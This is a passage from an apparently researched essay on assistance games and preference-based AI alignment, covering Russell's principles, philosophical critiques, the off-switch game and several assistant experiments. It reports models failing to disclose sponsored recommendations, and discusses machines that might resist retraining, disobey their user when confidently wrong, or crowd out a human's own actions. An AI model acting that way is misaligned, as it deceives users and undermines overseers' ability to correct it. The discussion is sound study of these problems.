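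Existing law covers part of the problem. The US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices. When the models in Wu and colleagues' tests raised a sponsored flight that the user hadn't asked about, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average. In a real product, that might break the law. *Monetizing Intelligence* also reports that Senator Edward Markey questioned seven AI companies about advertising in 2026 and introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors.

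Liability and audits can make it expensive for a firm to give R the wrong payoff, but an auditor still has to find out what R's payoff is. An auditor who checked only the final recommendation would miss an assistant that asked biased questions. Testing more of R's behaviour would help, but the program that asks before every hotel booking could pass those tests and still move H's savings without asking.

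## Should a machine aim to satisfy preferences at all?

Suppose an auditor could confirm that R's payoff is the same as H's, that H's preferences are coherent and stable, and that R knows them. R would then do whatever best satisfied those preferences. Some philosophers would still object, because they don't think satisfying people's preferences is the right aim for a machine.

Russell uses the word "preferences" broadly. A person's preferences rank whole future lives, so they cover everything she cares about, including her children, her promises and forests she will never visit, as well as her own comfort. In the interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell says that his first principle already covers people's long-run wish not to be enfeebled. So if H wanted to stay capable of thinking for herself, an R that did all her thinking for her would fail by Russell's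 own standard.

Russell also thinks it matters that R has no values of its own. If R didn't take its aims from the people it affects, a programmer, a firm or a government would have to choose them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) traces this position to utilitarianism, under which machines should maximise people's utilities instead of pursuing goals of their own. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Oxford's *Ethics in AI Colloquium* (2025), Russell wrote that some of the open questions about assistance games are "familiar to moral philosophers".

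### Four theses

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the wider outlook preferentism and divide it into four theses.

| Subject | Preferentist thesis | Their main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Human behaviour | People approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent | People construct preferences from values and reasons, which they can't always weigh against each other |
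| Rationality | A rational agent maximises expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to this standard | A rational agent can have gaps in its preferences, and a coherent agent can have terrible ones |
| Serving one person | An aligned system maximises the satisfaction of her preferences | Her preferences may change, conflict or be morally unacceptable |
| Serving many people | An aligned system maximises the satisfaction of their combined preferences | People's preferences may share no scale, and maximising the total can be unjust |

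They describe the theses as a cluster of views and say that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. Someone who grants that H's preferences are stable and known has accepted much of the first thesis but can still reject the other three.

Smart and colleagues tried to measure how common this outlook is. Of the 94 alignment papers they read, 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for values, 9 percent based values on principles, and 87 percent included some form of utility maximisation. Two people judged each paper. They agreed about 85 percent of the time on these questions but only 51 percent of the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed, so the finding that 53 percent did deserves little weight. The high figure for utility maximisation partly reflects their sample, since training with human feedback usually involves maximising a reward.

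Smart and colleagues conclude that anyone who adopts this framework must see values as individual, static and reducible to a single measure. This goes too far in Russell's case, since H's preferences can be about her community or its traditions. But he still needs to explain why R should act on those preferences.

### Wanting only what one can get

People sometimes want things only because they have the facts wrong. Suppose H refuses to see her brother because she wrongly believes he stole from their mother. The argument against satisfying her preference is that she holds it only because of this false belief, and that satisfying such a preference does her no good. Russell can accept both claims. If H could watch a film of each possible future, she would presumably learn that her brother was innocent. But R would then be acting on what H would want if she knew the truth, rather than on what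 she wants now.

Adaptive preferences are harder to deal with because they needn't involve a mistake. The philosopher Jon Elster compared them to the attitude of Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who were concerned with how people's preferences adapt to what is available to them.

1. People who can't get something often stop wanting it.
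2. A deprived person may therefore want very little, even if her preferences are consistent and she has no false beliefs.
3. A machine that aims only to satisfy her preferences has no reason to give her more than she wants.
4. Her deprivation is nevertheless a reason to give her more.
5. So satisfying her preferences can't be the machine's only proper aim.

For example, R can pay for one evening course. Amina had to leave school at ten and long ago stopped wanting an education, so she values the course at 2. Beth has a degree and values it at 5. R pays for Beth's course and will tend to favour people who have learned to expect more.

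A preferentist could question the third premise. If Amina saw a film of the life she would have with an education, she might prefer that life, and R would then have a reason to pay for her course. But she might watch the film and say that such a life isn't for her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences don't become more informed or rational by adapting to oppressive surroundings. Such preferences needn't become less informed either, so giving Amina more information may not undo the change.

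The fourth premise is also open to challenge. Someone who loses the use of her legs may stop caring about running and devote herself to music. She has adapted too, but it would be insulting to tell her that her contentment doesn't count. To treat her differently from Amina, R has to judge what each woman has lost and whether she was wronged, and it can't do that from their preferences alone. Russell knows that adaptation is a difficulty, and lists "plastic/adaptive preferences" among the features of real people in slides on the website of the Future of Life Institute (2019).

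### Choices, benefits and reasons

Suppose H gives up a holiday to look after a sick friend. Her choice shows that she prefers to stay, but not that staying is better for her, since she may expect a miserable week. Sen calls this kind of choice commitment. The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats people's preferences as evidence of what benefits them, but only when they are well informed and judging their own benefit. If Sen and Hausman are right, R can satisfy H's preferences without making her better off.

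Russell could reply that he never equated satisfying a person's preferences with making her better off. H cares about her friend, so R should help her look after him. This is a good reply, but it means that "beneficial" AI can't just mean AI that satisfies preferences, unless "beneficial" covers outcomes that are worse for the person R serves.

The difference matters when someone asks people what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would personally enjoy a language model that could produce copyrighted short stories. Some of the same people might think, all things considered, that a company shouldn't offer one. A developer who counted the answers might mistake how much people would enjoy the model for their view of what the company should do.

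H may prefer something without having good reason to want it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it records that one option ranks above another but not why. Suppose H would rather not hire a certain applicant. She may think he lacks experience, or she may dislike his religion. The ranking is the same, but R has a good reason to help her find someone else only if her concern is his experience. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three stages: a person judges the options by each of her values, weighs those judgements against one another where she can, and then decides. R could then consider why H has a preference as well as how strong it is.

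### Wanting other people to suffer

If satisfying preferences is all that matters, every preference an action satisfies counts in its favour. Some people want others to suffer, so causing that suffering would also count in an action's favour, at least to the extent that it satisfies those people's preference.

Suppose 1,000 spectators would each gain 1 unit from watching a woman's humiliation, and she would lose 600. The total is 400, so an R that added up preferences would arrange it. With 500 spectators the total is −100, so R would refuse, but only because the crowd was too small. The moral objection is that the spectators' enjoyment shouldn't count at all, so a designer can't answer it just by making sure the sum comes out against them.

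Russell largely agrees. In his slides, he proposes to "zero out" preferences such as sadism and envy, which would make the total −600 for a crowd of any size. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he considers someone whose religion requires killing another person and says that the right to life wins "every time". He infers that the weight of a religious belief has an upper limit.

Limiting how much each person's belief counts isn't enough, however. If each believer's wish counts for at most 1 and a life counts for 10,000, then 10,001 believers can outweigh the life. For the right to life to always prevail, R needs a rule that no sum of preferences can override.

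Either remedy relies on a moral judgement that R can't get by adding up preferences, since the spectators would reject that judgement. Either remedy also requires R to know people's reasons. Someone who wants her rich neighbour to pay more tax may be envious or may think the present system unfair. R would have to tell which, and its designers would have to decide that fairness counts and envy doesn't. Once they do, maximising the realisation of human preferences is no longer R's only objective.

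### Coherence is not enough

Designers can't use expected utility theory to make these judgements. It requires a person's preferences to be coherent, and someone who always prefers more suffering to less can meet that requirement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it as a theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns how to pursue one's ends. The theory gives no guidance on how to value human and animal lives, or on when a democracy may give up equality for efficiency. Acceptable and unacceptable preferences can be equally coherent, so coherence can't justify acting on them.

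A defender of assistance games can agree, because R gets its ends from people and uses the theory only to pursue them. But then the decision to serve those ends needs a moral defence, such as the utilitarian one, and the mathematics of the game doesn't provide that defence.

Rationality also doesn't clearly require R to fill the gaps in H's preferences. The usual argument is that gaps make a person exploitable. Suppose H has a nursing job that pays $100 more than usual. She has no preference between that job and carpentry, so she agrees to swap. She also has no preference between carpentry and nursing at ordinary pay, so she swaps again and ends up $100 worse off in the same profession. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Thornley's reply that H can avoid this loss by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down. She would then refuse the second swap, because she has turned down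 the better-paid nursing job. R could follow the same rule for her without inventing a preference between the careers.

### From what people do to what a machine should do

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no amount of information about H could establish the right aim for R.

1. Records of what people choose and say describe how things are.
2. As Hume argued, descriptions alone never imply how things ought to be.
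3. H's behaviour therefore can't establish what R ought to do.
4. Designers can assume that H's values take the form of a utility function for R to serve, and use her behaviour only to estimate it.
5. But this assumption is itself normative, so it needs a defence that her behaviour can't provide.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that R can't work out from H's behaviour alone which of her actions are mistakes. Spizzirri is concerned with the form of R's objective, and calls the utility function "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice". R's uncertainty doesn't help, because R is uncertain which utility function H has but assumes she has one.

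The argument shows that Russell needs to defend his first principle, but not that he can't. Every proposed aim for a machine needs a normative premise, including Spizzirri's proposal for machines whose values keep developing through interaction with people. Russell hardly disguises his normative commitment, since he presents his principles as guidance for developers.

Spizzirri also claims that the assumption is false. Hume's argument is not enough to show this, so Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, no single utility function can represent them all completely. His view is influential, but a preferentist can dispute it.

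One could also try to bridge Hume's gap by assuming that objective moral facts exist and that people's behaviour is evidence of them. Spizzirri replies that philosophers who believe in such facts disagree about what they are, and that nobody would know whether a machine had found them or had only learned people's biases. So even if moral facts exist, a designer couldn't tell from that alone what to build.

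### Who does the idealising?

Defenders of preferentism often argue that R should satisfy improved versions of people's preferences. The economist John Harsanyi proposed counting what people would want if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind to choose. He also excluded malicious preferences. H would then want to see her brother, and the spectators' wishes would not count.

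Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, points out that R would have to look at people's actual preferences through a "corrective lens or filter". Someone has to design that filter, so the approach no longer relies only on observing what people want.

What H would want if she knew more can depend on how she learned it. Suppose she wants to climb a dangerous mountain. She might still want to go if she had read the accident statistics, but not if she had watched a film of a fatal fall. After a summer with experienced climbers, she might want to go without a guide. In each case she would know more than she does now, and it isn't obvious which version of her R should obey. If R's designers choose, their own attitude to risk may determine what R does, while R appears to be following H's wishes.

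Designers could leave the choice to H. In his summary of *Human Compatible*, Rohin Shah mentions that R could learn H's meta-preferences, her preferences about how her preferences should change. For example, she might trust the judgement she would reach after a week's thought, but not one reached after watching frightening films. Spizzirri objects that meta-preferences are values too and can conflict in the same way. Designers would have to use still higher preferences to settle those conflicts, and this either goes on forever or ends in an arbitrary choice.

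This objection is less troubling than it sounds when only one person is involved. If H has thought about how she wants to make decisions, stopping at her answer isn't arbitrary, because it is her life. Amina's case is harder because the same upbringing that made her stop wanting an education may also have taught her not to question what she wants. R could then follow her meta-preferences and still leave her without an education.

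Gabriel adds that considering only informed preferences does little to exclude preferences for self-harm or cruelty. A sadist may know exactly how much his victim suffers and enjoy it all the more. Harsanyi excludes that preference with a separate moral rule, and Gabriel likewise thinks designers may need to set further limits on what a machine can do.

### Interests and autonomy

R could instead aim at people's interests, meaning what is good for them whether or not they want it. Gabriel discusses Sen's account of interests, which holds that people's welfare depends on their capabilities, or what they are able to do and to be. On this account, R has a reason to pay for Amina's course, because she lacks abilities that Beth already has. According to Gabriel, a machine that served interests wouldn't help people harm themselves, and it would be less likely to harm others when it acted for a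 group.

The obvious danger is paternalism, since R might keep H off her mountain for her own good. Sen's account reduces this danger because it concerns what people can do rather than what they do. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the first could eat if she chose. R should therefore make sure that food is available without making anyone eat it. Similarly, it should offer Amina the course and let her refuse.

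But some choices destroy the abilities that R is supposed to protect. If H climbs the mountain and falls, she may lose nearly all of them. R therefore has to decide whether her present freedom matters more than her future abilities, and someone has to decide which abilities R should protect.

A preferentist can therefore appeal to autonomy. H has a right to run her own life, even badly, and the preferentist may think R should satisfy her preferences for that reason, whether or not this benefits her. This is a strong argument against an R that would keep her at home. However, a right to run one's life is a right to make decisions, and R can satisfy H's preferences without letting her make any. If R knew her preferences perfectly, it could choose the job, home and friends she would prefer.

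Russell could answer that people want to decide for themselves, and that R would take this preference into account. But then autonomy is one preference among many. If deciding for herself is worth 5 to H, R should decide for her whenever doing so gains her more than 5. Someone who believes H has a right to decide would object even if the gain were 50. On that view, H's autonomy limits how R may pursue its aims, and R shouldn't trade it off against her other preferences.

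### The good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role. For example, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should try to be a good assistant.

- It doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, or that what she wants in one situation carries over to another.
- When her options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice and doesn't pretend to know which is best.
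- It understands that her values can matter more than her immediate requests. It lets those values develop without manipulating them.
- It respects other people. If she wants to hurt someone in anger, it may try to dissuade her, and it may refuse to help.

R would still learn H's preferences, because it can't help her without knowing what she is trying to do. But it would treat them as evidence of her values and of how to help her, and would no longer try to maximise their satisfaction.

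Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train language models in roughly this way. The people who rate a model's answers usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful an answer is, rather than which answer they would most like to receive as users. Developers call these ratings preferences, but they are judgements about whether an answer meets a standard.

Roles also help with what Russell calls the Somalia problem. An assistant that gave everyone's welfare equal weight would leave its owner to help worse-off people in Somalia, so nobody would buy one. An accountant is allowed to work for her client without first checking whether a stranger needs her more, but not to help the client commit fraud. A role can allow R to favour H within similar limits.

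It is less clear what a good assistant does when its norms conflict. Suppose H wants to climb the mountain and also wants to see her children grow up. R could respect her decision, or treat her commitment to her children as the deeper value and try to stop her. The description of a good assistant gives some support to both. Spizzirri similarly complains that instructions to be "helpful" and "harmless" state a conflict without resolving it. The system still has to prioritize one in each case. It learns how to do so in training, and even its designers may not be able to see what it has learned.

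A role can also have bad norms. Many households once expected servants to obey without question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that many social norms are oppressive, so they need a way to decide which norms an assistant should follow.

### Who has to agree?

The preferentist way to decide is to combine everyone's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the usual argument for this, which is a theorem of Harsanyi's. Suppose that every person and the machine maximise expected utility, and that everyone has the same beliefs. Suppose also that the machine prefers x to y whenever every person does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

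U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

Here Uᵢ(x) is how good outcome x is by person i's preferences, and wᵢ is the weight that person receives. The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that someone who didn't know which person she would turn out to be should consider each equally likely. But equal weights would count the spectators' cruel preferences along with all the others, unless someone removed them first.

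Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that anyone could build such a machine, or would want to. They argue that calculating the best outcome for all of humanity is intractable, and that every developer with a realistic chance of trying has investors and governments to satisfy. They favour a contractualist approach, in which the people affected by a system negotiate the norms it should follow.

This seems to bring preferences back, because people negotiate for what they want. Suppose two groups can gain 100 together by agreeing on rules for a shared system. Without an agreement, one would get 60 and the other 10. If they split the extra 30 equally, they end up with 75 and 25. Both do better, but the gap between them is still 50. If the poorer group had learned to expect little, it might have settled for 15.

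Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore add a condition of fairness. One version requires the parties to start from a fair bargaining position, and another, from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, requires norms that nobody could reasonably reject. They leave the choice open but lean towards the more demanding versions. On Scanlon's version, Amina could reasonably reject rules that left her without schooling, even if she would have signed them, and the spectators couldn't reasonably reject a ban on humiliating people. The final standard is then people's reasons rather than their preferences. But someone has to judge which objections are reasonable, much as someone had to decide which version of the climber to obey.

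Counting votes doesn't avoid that judgement. If most of the people who rate a model's answers don't recognise antisemitic tropes, a model that follows the majority will repeat them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people such answers harm most, partly because they tend to know more about the harm. A developer who does this has to decide whose opinions matter most before counting them.

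*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an attempt to align a language model using input from the public. One principle it lists favours the response that "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person would more likely say". People with opposite views on assisted dying could all accept this wording, because each would imagine a wise person who shared their view. The training process would then determine which view the model favoured.

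Even so, preferences play a smaller part here than they do under preferentism. People use them, along with their reasons, to argue about rules they can inspect and revise. The machine then has to follow a limited set of rules instead of working out the best outcome for everyone each time it acts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to find it much easier to agree on norms than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. This is plausible for a rule against helping to kill people, but less so for rules about what to tell someone who wants to die.

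Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people who can't agree could run separate systems, as long as those systems have little effect on anyone else. They hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards for systems that seriously affect others. They also suggest that a machine could follow norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. But R or its designers would have to predict the result of a negotiation that never took place, and their assumptions about who took part and what those people knew could decide the result.

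## Are the idealised assumptions a starting point or a flaw?

Defenders of assistance games see the idealised assumptions as a starting point, and few claim that they are true. In their view, the model lets researchers state problems precisely, and researchers can replace each false assumption later. Whether this answers the critics depends on whether the results still hold after those changes.

### What the model is for

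Hadfield-Menell told Filan that he and his co-authors intended the 2016 game to be the "simplest base case" of an assistance game. They took a standard planning model with one decision-maker and made the smallest addition they could, a second player who can't see the reward.

Rohin Shah calls assistance games "math poetry about what we want". He compares them to Yudkowsky's idea of acting on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, which he calls English poetry. Both describe a good result without explaining how to build a machine that achieves it. Shah thinks it would be a mistake to literally run an optimal pair of strategies from the 2016 game, most obviously because the game assumes a fixed reward function and people change. But he sees no reason to expect this flaw in a capable AI system unless someone designs it that way.

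Lawrence Chan, the first author of *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, was a doctoral student at Russell's research centre in Berkeley when he described the group's work in 2022. By his rough estimate, fewer than half of its members focused on the safety of very advanced AI, and perhaps a quarter of those, or at most about one member in eight, worked on assistance games. He also reported another student's informal survey, in which two thirds of respondents agreed more with Yudkowsky than with Russell about deference. Chan regards the off-switch game as a description of why people want machines to accept correction, not as an algorithm anyone should implement.

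As an analytical tool, the model has produced some results that would be hard to reach without it, including one about how H should communicate. Suppose she moves around a maze while R watches. If R assumes she is just trying to solve the maze, it learns a limited amount about what she wants, but her mistakes do limited damage. She could instead use her moves as a code for her whole reward function. R would then learn far more, but if it read the code differently from how she meant it, nothing would limit the harm. Hadfield-Menell says this turns the problem of specifying preferences into the problem of specifying how to specify them.

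Another result came from his work on inverse reward design, which treats a written reward function as evidence of what H wants. In his example, designers write a reward function for a robot that looks for gold in a park with dirt paths and grass. The robot later goes to Hawaii, which has lava. The reward function gives lava some value, but the designers never thought about lava, and any other value would have produced the same behaviour in the park. R should therefore be very unsure how bad lava is.

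A cautious R might choose the option with the best worst case. When Hadfield-Menell tried this, it failed, because adding a constant to every value in a reward function doesn't change how well the function fits the evidence. Suppose R is considering two reward functions. The path is worth 5 under both, while the lava is worth 6 under the first and −10 under the second. The path has the better worst case, so R stays on it. But if R's calculations happen to add 20 to both values in the second function, the lava's worst case becomes 6 while the path's stays at 5, so R drives into the lava.

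The remedy is for the designers to pick one option and require every candidate reward function to give it the same value. R then takes whichever option they picked, whether that is staying on the path or driving into the lava. The designers therefore have to decide what R should do when it is unsure, because R can't work that out from its uncertainty. Someone who only asked for a cautious robot could easily miss the need for this decision.

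### When removing an assumption changes the answer

Philosophers of science distinguish idealisations that a modeller can remove without changing the result from those on which the result depends. The same idealisation can be of either kind, depending on the conclusion drawn from it. A physicist who ignores air resistance when she calculates how long a cannonball takes to fall from a tower can add it later and get nearly the same time. If she ignores it for a feather, her answer will be badly wrong.

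Uncertainty can still give R a reason to ask H even if we drop the assumption that she never errs. In Russell's hotel example, asking remains R's best choice as long as she answers wrongly no more than about 31 percent of the time. But it is no longer true that R never loses by asking, because an R that is confident enough will bypass anyone who makes mistakes at all.

Both conclusions depend on the common payoff. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes a machine that already tries to optimise a human's utility function, and calls building one a difficult open problem. If R's only objective were to earn a commission on the hotel, H's refusal would give it no reason to stop. The paper proposes a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing it accepts updates.

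The following table shows how researchers have relaxed the main assumptions, and what each change costs.

| Assumption | What relaxes it | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| H's preferences rank every pair of options | Several scores for each option | A single total for R to maximise |
| H's wants never change | Dynamic Reward MDPs | A single answer to whose wants count |
| H knows what she wants | The assistive bandit | R's ability to take her requests at face value |
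| H understands how the world works | Assistants that correct her beliefs | Time spent on needless corrections |
| H is nearly rational | Human models learned from recordings | Coverage of tasks in which nobody knows the goal |
| H answers R correctly | Off-switch games with mistakes | The guarantee that R defers |
| H and R agree in advance how to play | Learning over many rounds | Any efficient guarantee above about 63 percent of the best reward |
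| H and R see the same things | Partially observable games | The assurance that R hides nothing from H |
| H, R and the world are separate | Infra-Bayesian physicalism | So far, a practical assistant |
| R's payoff is H's payoff | Games with several people | H's reason to be honest with R |
| R should satisfy preferences | Norms for an assistant's role | One formula that decides every case |

Some of these drawbacks are tolerable. *Fix the Mind, Not the Move* (2026) tested an assistant that works out what a player has misunderstood. The researchers had twenty people play a cooking game but withheld some instructions, such as how to open a locked door. The assistant watched their first attempt and then gave them written advice. They received an average of 1.90 useful tips per session and 1.64 that told them something they already knew, but they still rated the assistant's helpfulness at 4.27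 out of 5. However, everyone had the same goal, so the assistant only had to work out what the players believed, not what they wanted.

Other researchers also relax one assumption while keeping the rest. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, for example, simplify coordination but keep the shared prior. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* still starts with a single utility scale in its version of the game. H sends R a message, and both players know all the parameters that describe her tastes and mistakes.

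This is a reasonable way to do research, but the separate solutions may not fit together. In the assistive bandit, H's tastes are fixed but she needs to discover them, so R helps by occasionally bringing her coffee she hasn't asked for. If R can also change her tastes, the same cups might make her like coffee when she otherwise wouldn't have. A rule against influencing her would then forbid what the bandit model recommends. In both cases she starts by asking for tea and ends by asking for coffee, so R can't tell from her requests whether she has discovered a taste or acquired one. A model that combined the two relaxations would need a further assumption to distinguish discovering a taste from acquiring one.

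### The critics' rejoinders

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo calls the approach a "wrong-way reduction", a supposed simplification that replaces a problem with a harder one. He considers uncertainty a distraction.

The off switch illustrates how he could be right. People want a machine that stops when they tell it to. An assistance game provides this only if designers can write down a good prior and a good model of the human, while a switch that overrides R needs neither. Carey's R with the sign error was uncertain about θ and still didn't stop.

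Ngo's criticism is stronger against Russell, who presents assistance games as the basis for provably beneficial machines, than against Shah and Chan, who don't propose to build machines by solving the game.

Chan himself thinks the approach has little margin for error. A mistake in R's prior or update rule can make it stop listening to people just when they most need it to. Hadfield-Menell told Filan about some evidence for this from a simulation he ran with Smitha Milli. In it, H repeatedly told R which of ten actions she wanted, and R could obey or choose another. When R knew which features of the actions mattered to her, it earned more by using its own judgement than by always obeying. Adding irrelevant features to R's model did little harm, because R eventually learned to ignore them. But when the model left out features that did matter, R could become confidently wrong, and in some cases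 it disobeyed her in the first round.

This result suggests that designers can't treat all simplifications alike, because leaving out something H cares about is much more dangerous than including something she doesn't. Hadfield-Menell concludes that R should simply obey for a long initial period unless its designers are confident that they have identified the relevant features. Including extra features to avoid missing any gives R many more possible reward functions to consider, so H has to give it more information before it becomes useful.

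Flint's point that designers use the agent model both in their own theory and inside the machine is a more general objection to the scaffolding defence. The physicist can add air resistance to her equations when the feather lands late, and researchers can just as easily drop the fixed θ from their theory. But an R built with a fixed θ has no hypothesis in which Alice's taste in food has changed, and watching her for longer won't give it one. Its designers may not have foreseen the need for one.

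One reply is that the designers can revise R's model from outside. Hadfield-Menell notes that companies keep adapting a real system after training it, as their goals and the world change, and he thinks assistance games could make this continuing oversight part of the mathematics. This reply works well for a recommender system that engineers retrain every week. For a machine that could resist retraining, it works only if the machine allows the change, and an R with a wrong model of people may also misjudge whether the new model is better. Hadfield-Menell thinks it is probably a mistake to build systems that become fully rational optimisers in the limit, and he expects managing goals to matter as much in a safe system as achieving them.

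### A test in Minecraft

The Minecraft experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues is the main test of whether researchers can replace the assumptions and still get a useful assistant. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, while this one had more than 10⁴⁰⁰ because each goal was a complete house made from ten types of block, including air. The player and the assistant both earned 1 point when either correctly placed or removed a block, and both lost 1 point when either made a mistake.

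An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method had to learn to guess the house and to act on its guesses from the same noisy reward. Most of its early blocks were wrong and lost it points, so it ended up building almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues got slightly better results by dropping the common payoff and rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. This removed a reason for the assistant to let the player work, and they warn that it could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the player from placing blocks in order to place them itself.

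Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the player will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go. With a simulated player, the assistant built about 27 percent of the house and reduced the player's actions from 200 to 158.

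The assistant also needed a model of the player. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight, trained an assistant with each and tested every assistant with all eight. Two of the models maximised reward, and one of these approximated Boltzmann rationality. Three imitated the people in the 18 recorded sessions, and three combined imitation with planning. The reward-maximising models produced the worst assistants and the combined models the best. The assumption of near-rationality therefore mattered in this game, but the researchers could replace it and keep the rest of the framework.

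Sixteen people then tried the assistant trained with one of the combined models. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then once in each of four conditions, in varying order. They were told nothing about their assistants. The table gives their average ratings.

| Assistant | Helpfulness out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
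| Expert human player | 4.0 |

Participants were impressed by how the AI assistant learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it often removed the others. The comparison with imitation is less informative, because the researchers had only nine sessions with a human assistant to imitate. They also didn't test the full method that companies use to train chatbots on human feedback, which is hard to apply in Minecraft.

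Laidlaw and colleagues dropped the assumptions that the two policies are an optimal pair, that H is nearly rational, and that R's beliefs are calculated exactly, but they kept most of the others. They assigned each participant a house to build and provided a blueprint, and the house never changed. Both players saw the same world. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so R's prior was roughly right. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an assistance game can cope with an enormous number of goals and with realistic mistakes, but it didn't test what R would do for someone who was designing her house as she built it and might decide she liked a wall that R had misplaced.

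### From houses to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. The players' actions would be messages, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play H, and another would judge whether R had completed the task. Since the judge would have the task description, R would gain less by fooling H than it does when H's ratings determine its reward.

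*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to conversation without further training. Its assistant decides in three steps whether to ask a question.

1. A language model lists several things H might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It simulates her answers to possible questions and estimates how much better R could act after hearing them.
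3. R asks a question if the expected result, minus the trouble it causes her, is better than the result of acting now.

Suppose R thinks there is a 60 percent chance that H wants tea and a 40 percent chance that she wants coffee. The right drink is worth 10 to her, the wrong one is worth nothing, and having to answer a question subtracts 1. If R gets only one attempt, bringing tea is worth 6 on average and asking is worth 9, so R should ask. But if H can exchange the wrong drink for the right one, losing 2 in the process, bringing tea is worth 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 9.2 on average, so R should bring tea without asking.

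On a set of household tasks, this assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. The assistant even did better than one that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models, by contrast, asked for less clarification when they had more time to reason.

The method also addresses a problem that Shah and Chan both raised. An assistance game needs explicit probabilities for a vast number of possible reward functions, and they doubted that anyone would have a good way to calculate these before very advanced AI arrived. In 2022 Chan joked that the only option was to ask a large language model how uncertain it was. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do something close to this and get useful results, although the scores only have to be good enough to choose between asking and acting on everyday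 requests.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, one of their co-authors, also co-wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. One can consistently reject preference satisfaction as the general aim for machines and still use an assistance game to decide when to ask a question. In these tasks, θ represents what someone means by a request, which is much more likely to be stable and known to her than everything she wants from life.

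Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also relax the assumption that R has the right human model. They give R one model of the user and test R with a different one. But both are language models, so they may share the same misconceptions about people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that an assistant trained with a role-playing language model may fail with real users, who rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

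*Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compared simulated users with real people in a cooking simulator. Its measure of how well an assistant interacts matched people's preferences in 78.5 percent of comparisons between assistants. The simulated users behaved like people in most respects, including how much they trusted the assistant and how they felt about interruptions, but they spoke to it much more often. An R that learned from them might expect H to speak up whenever she disliked something, and so take a real person's silence as approval.
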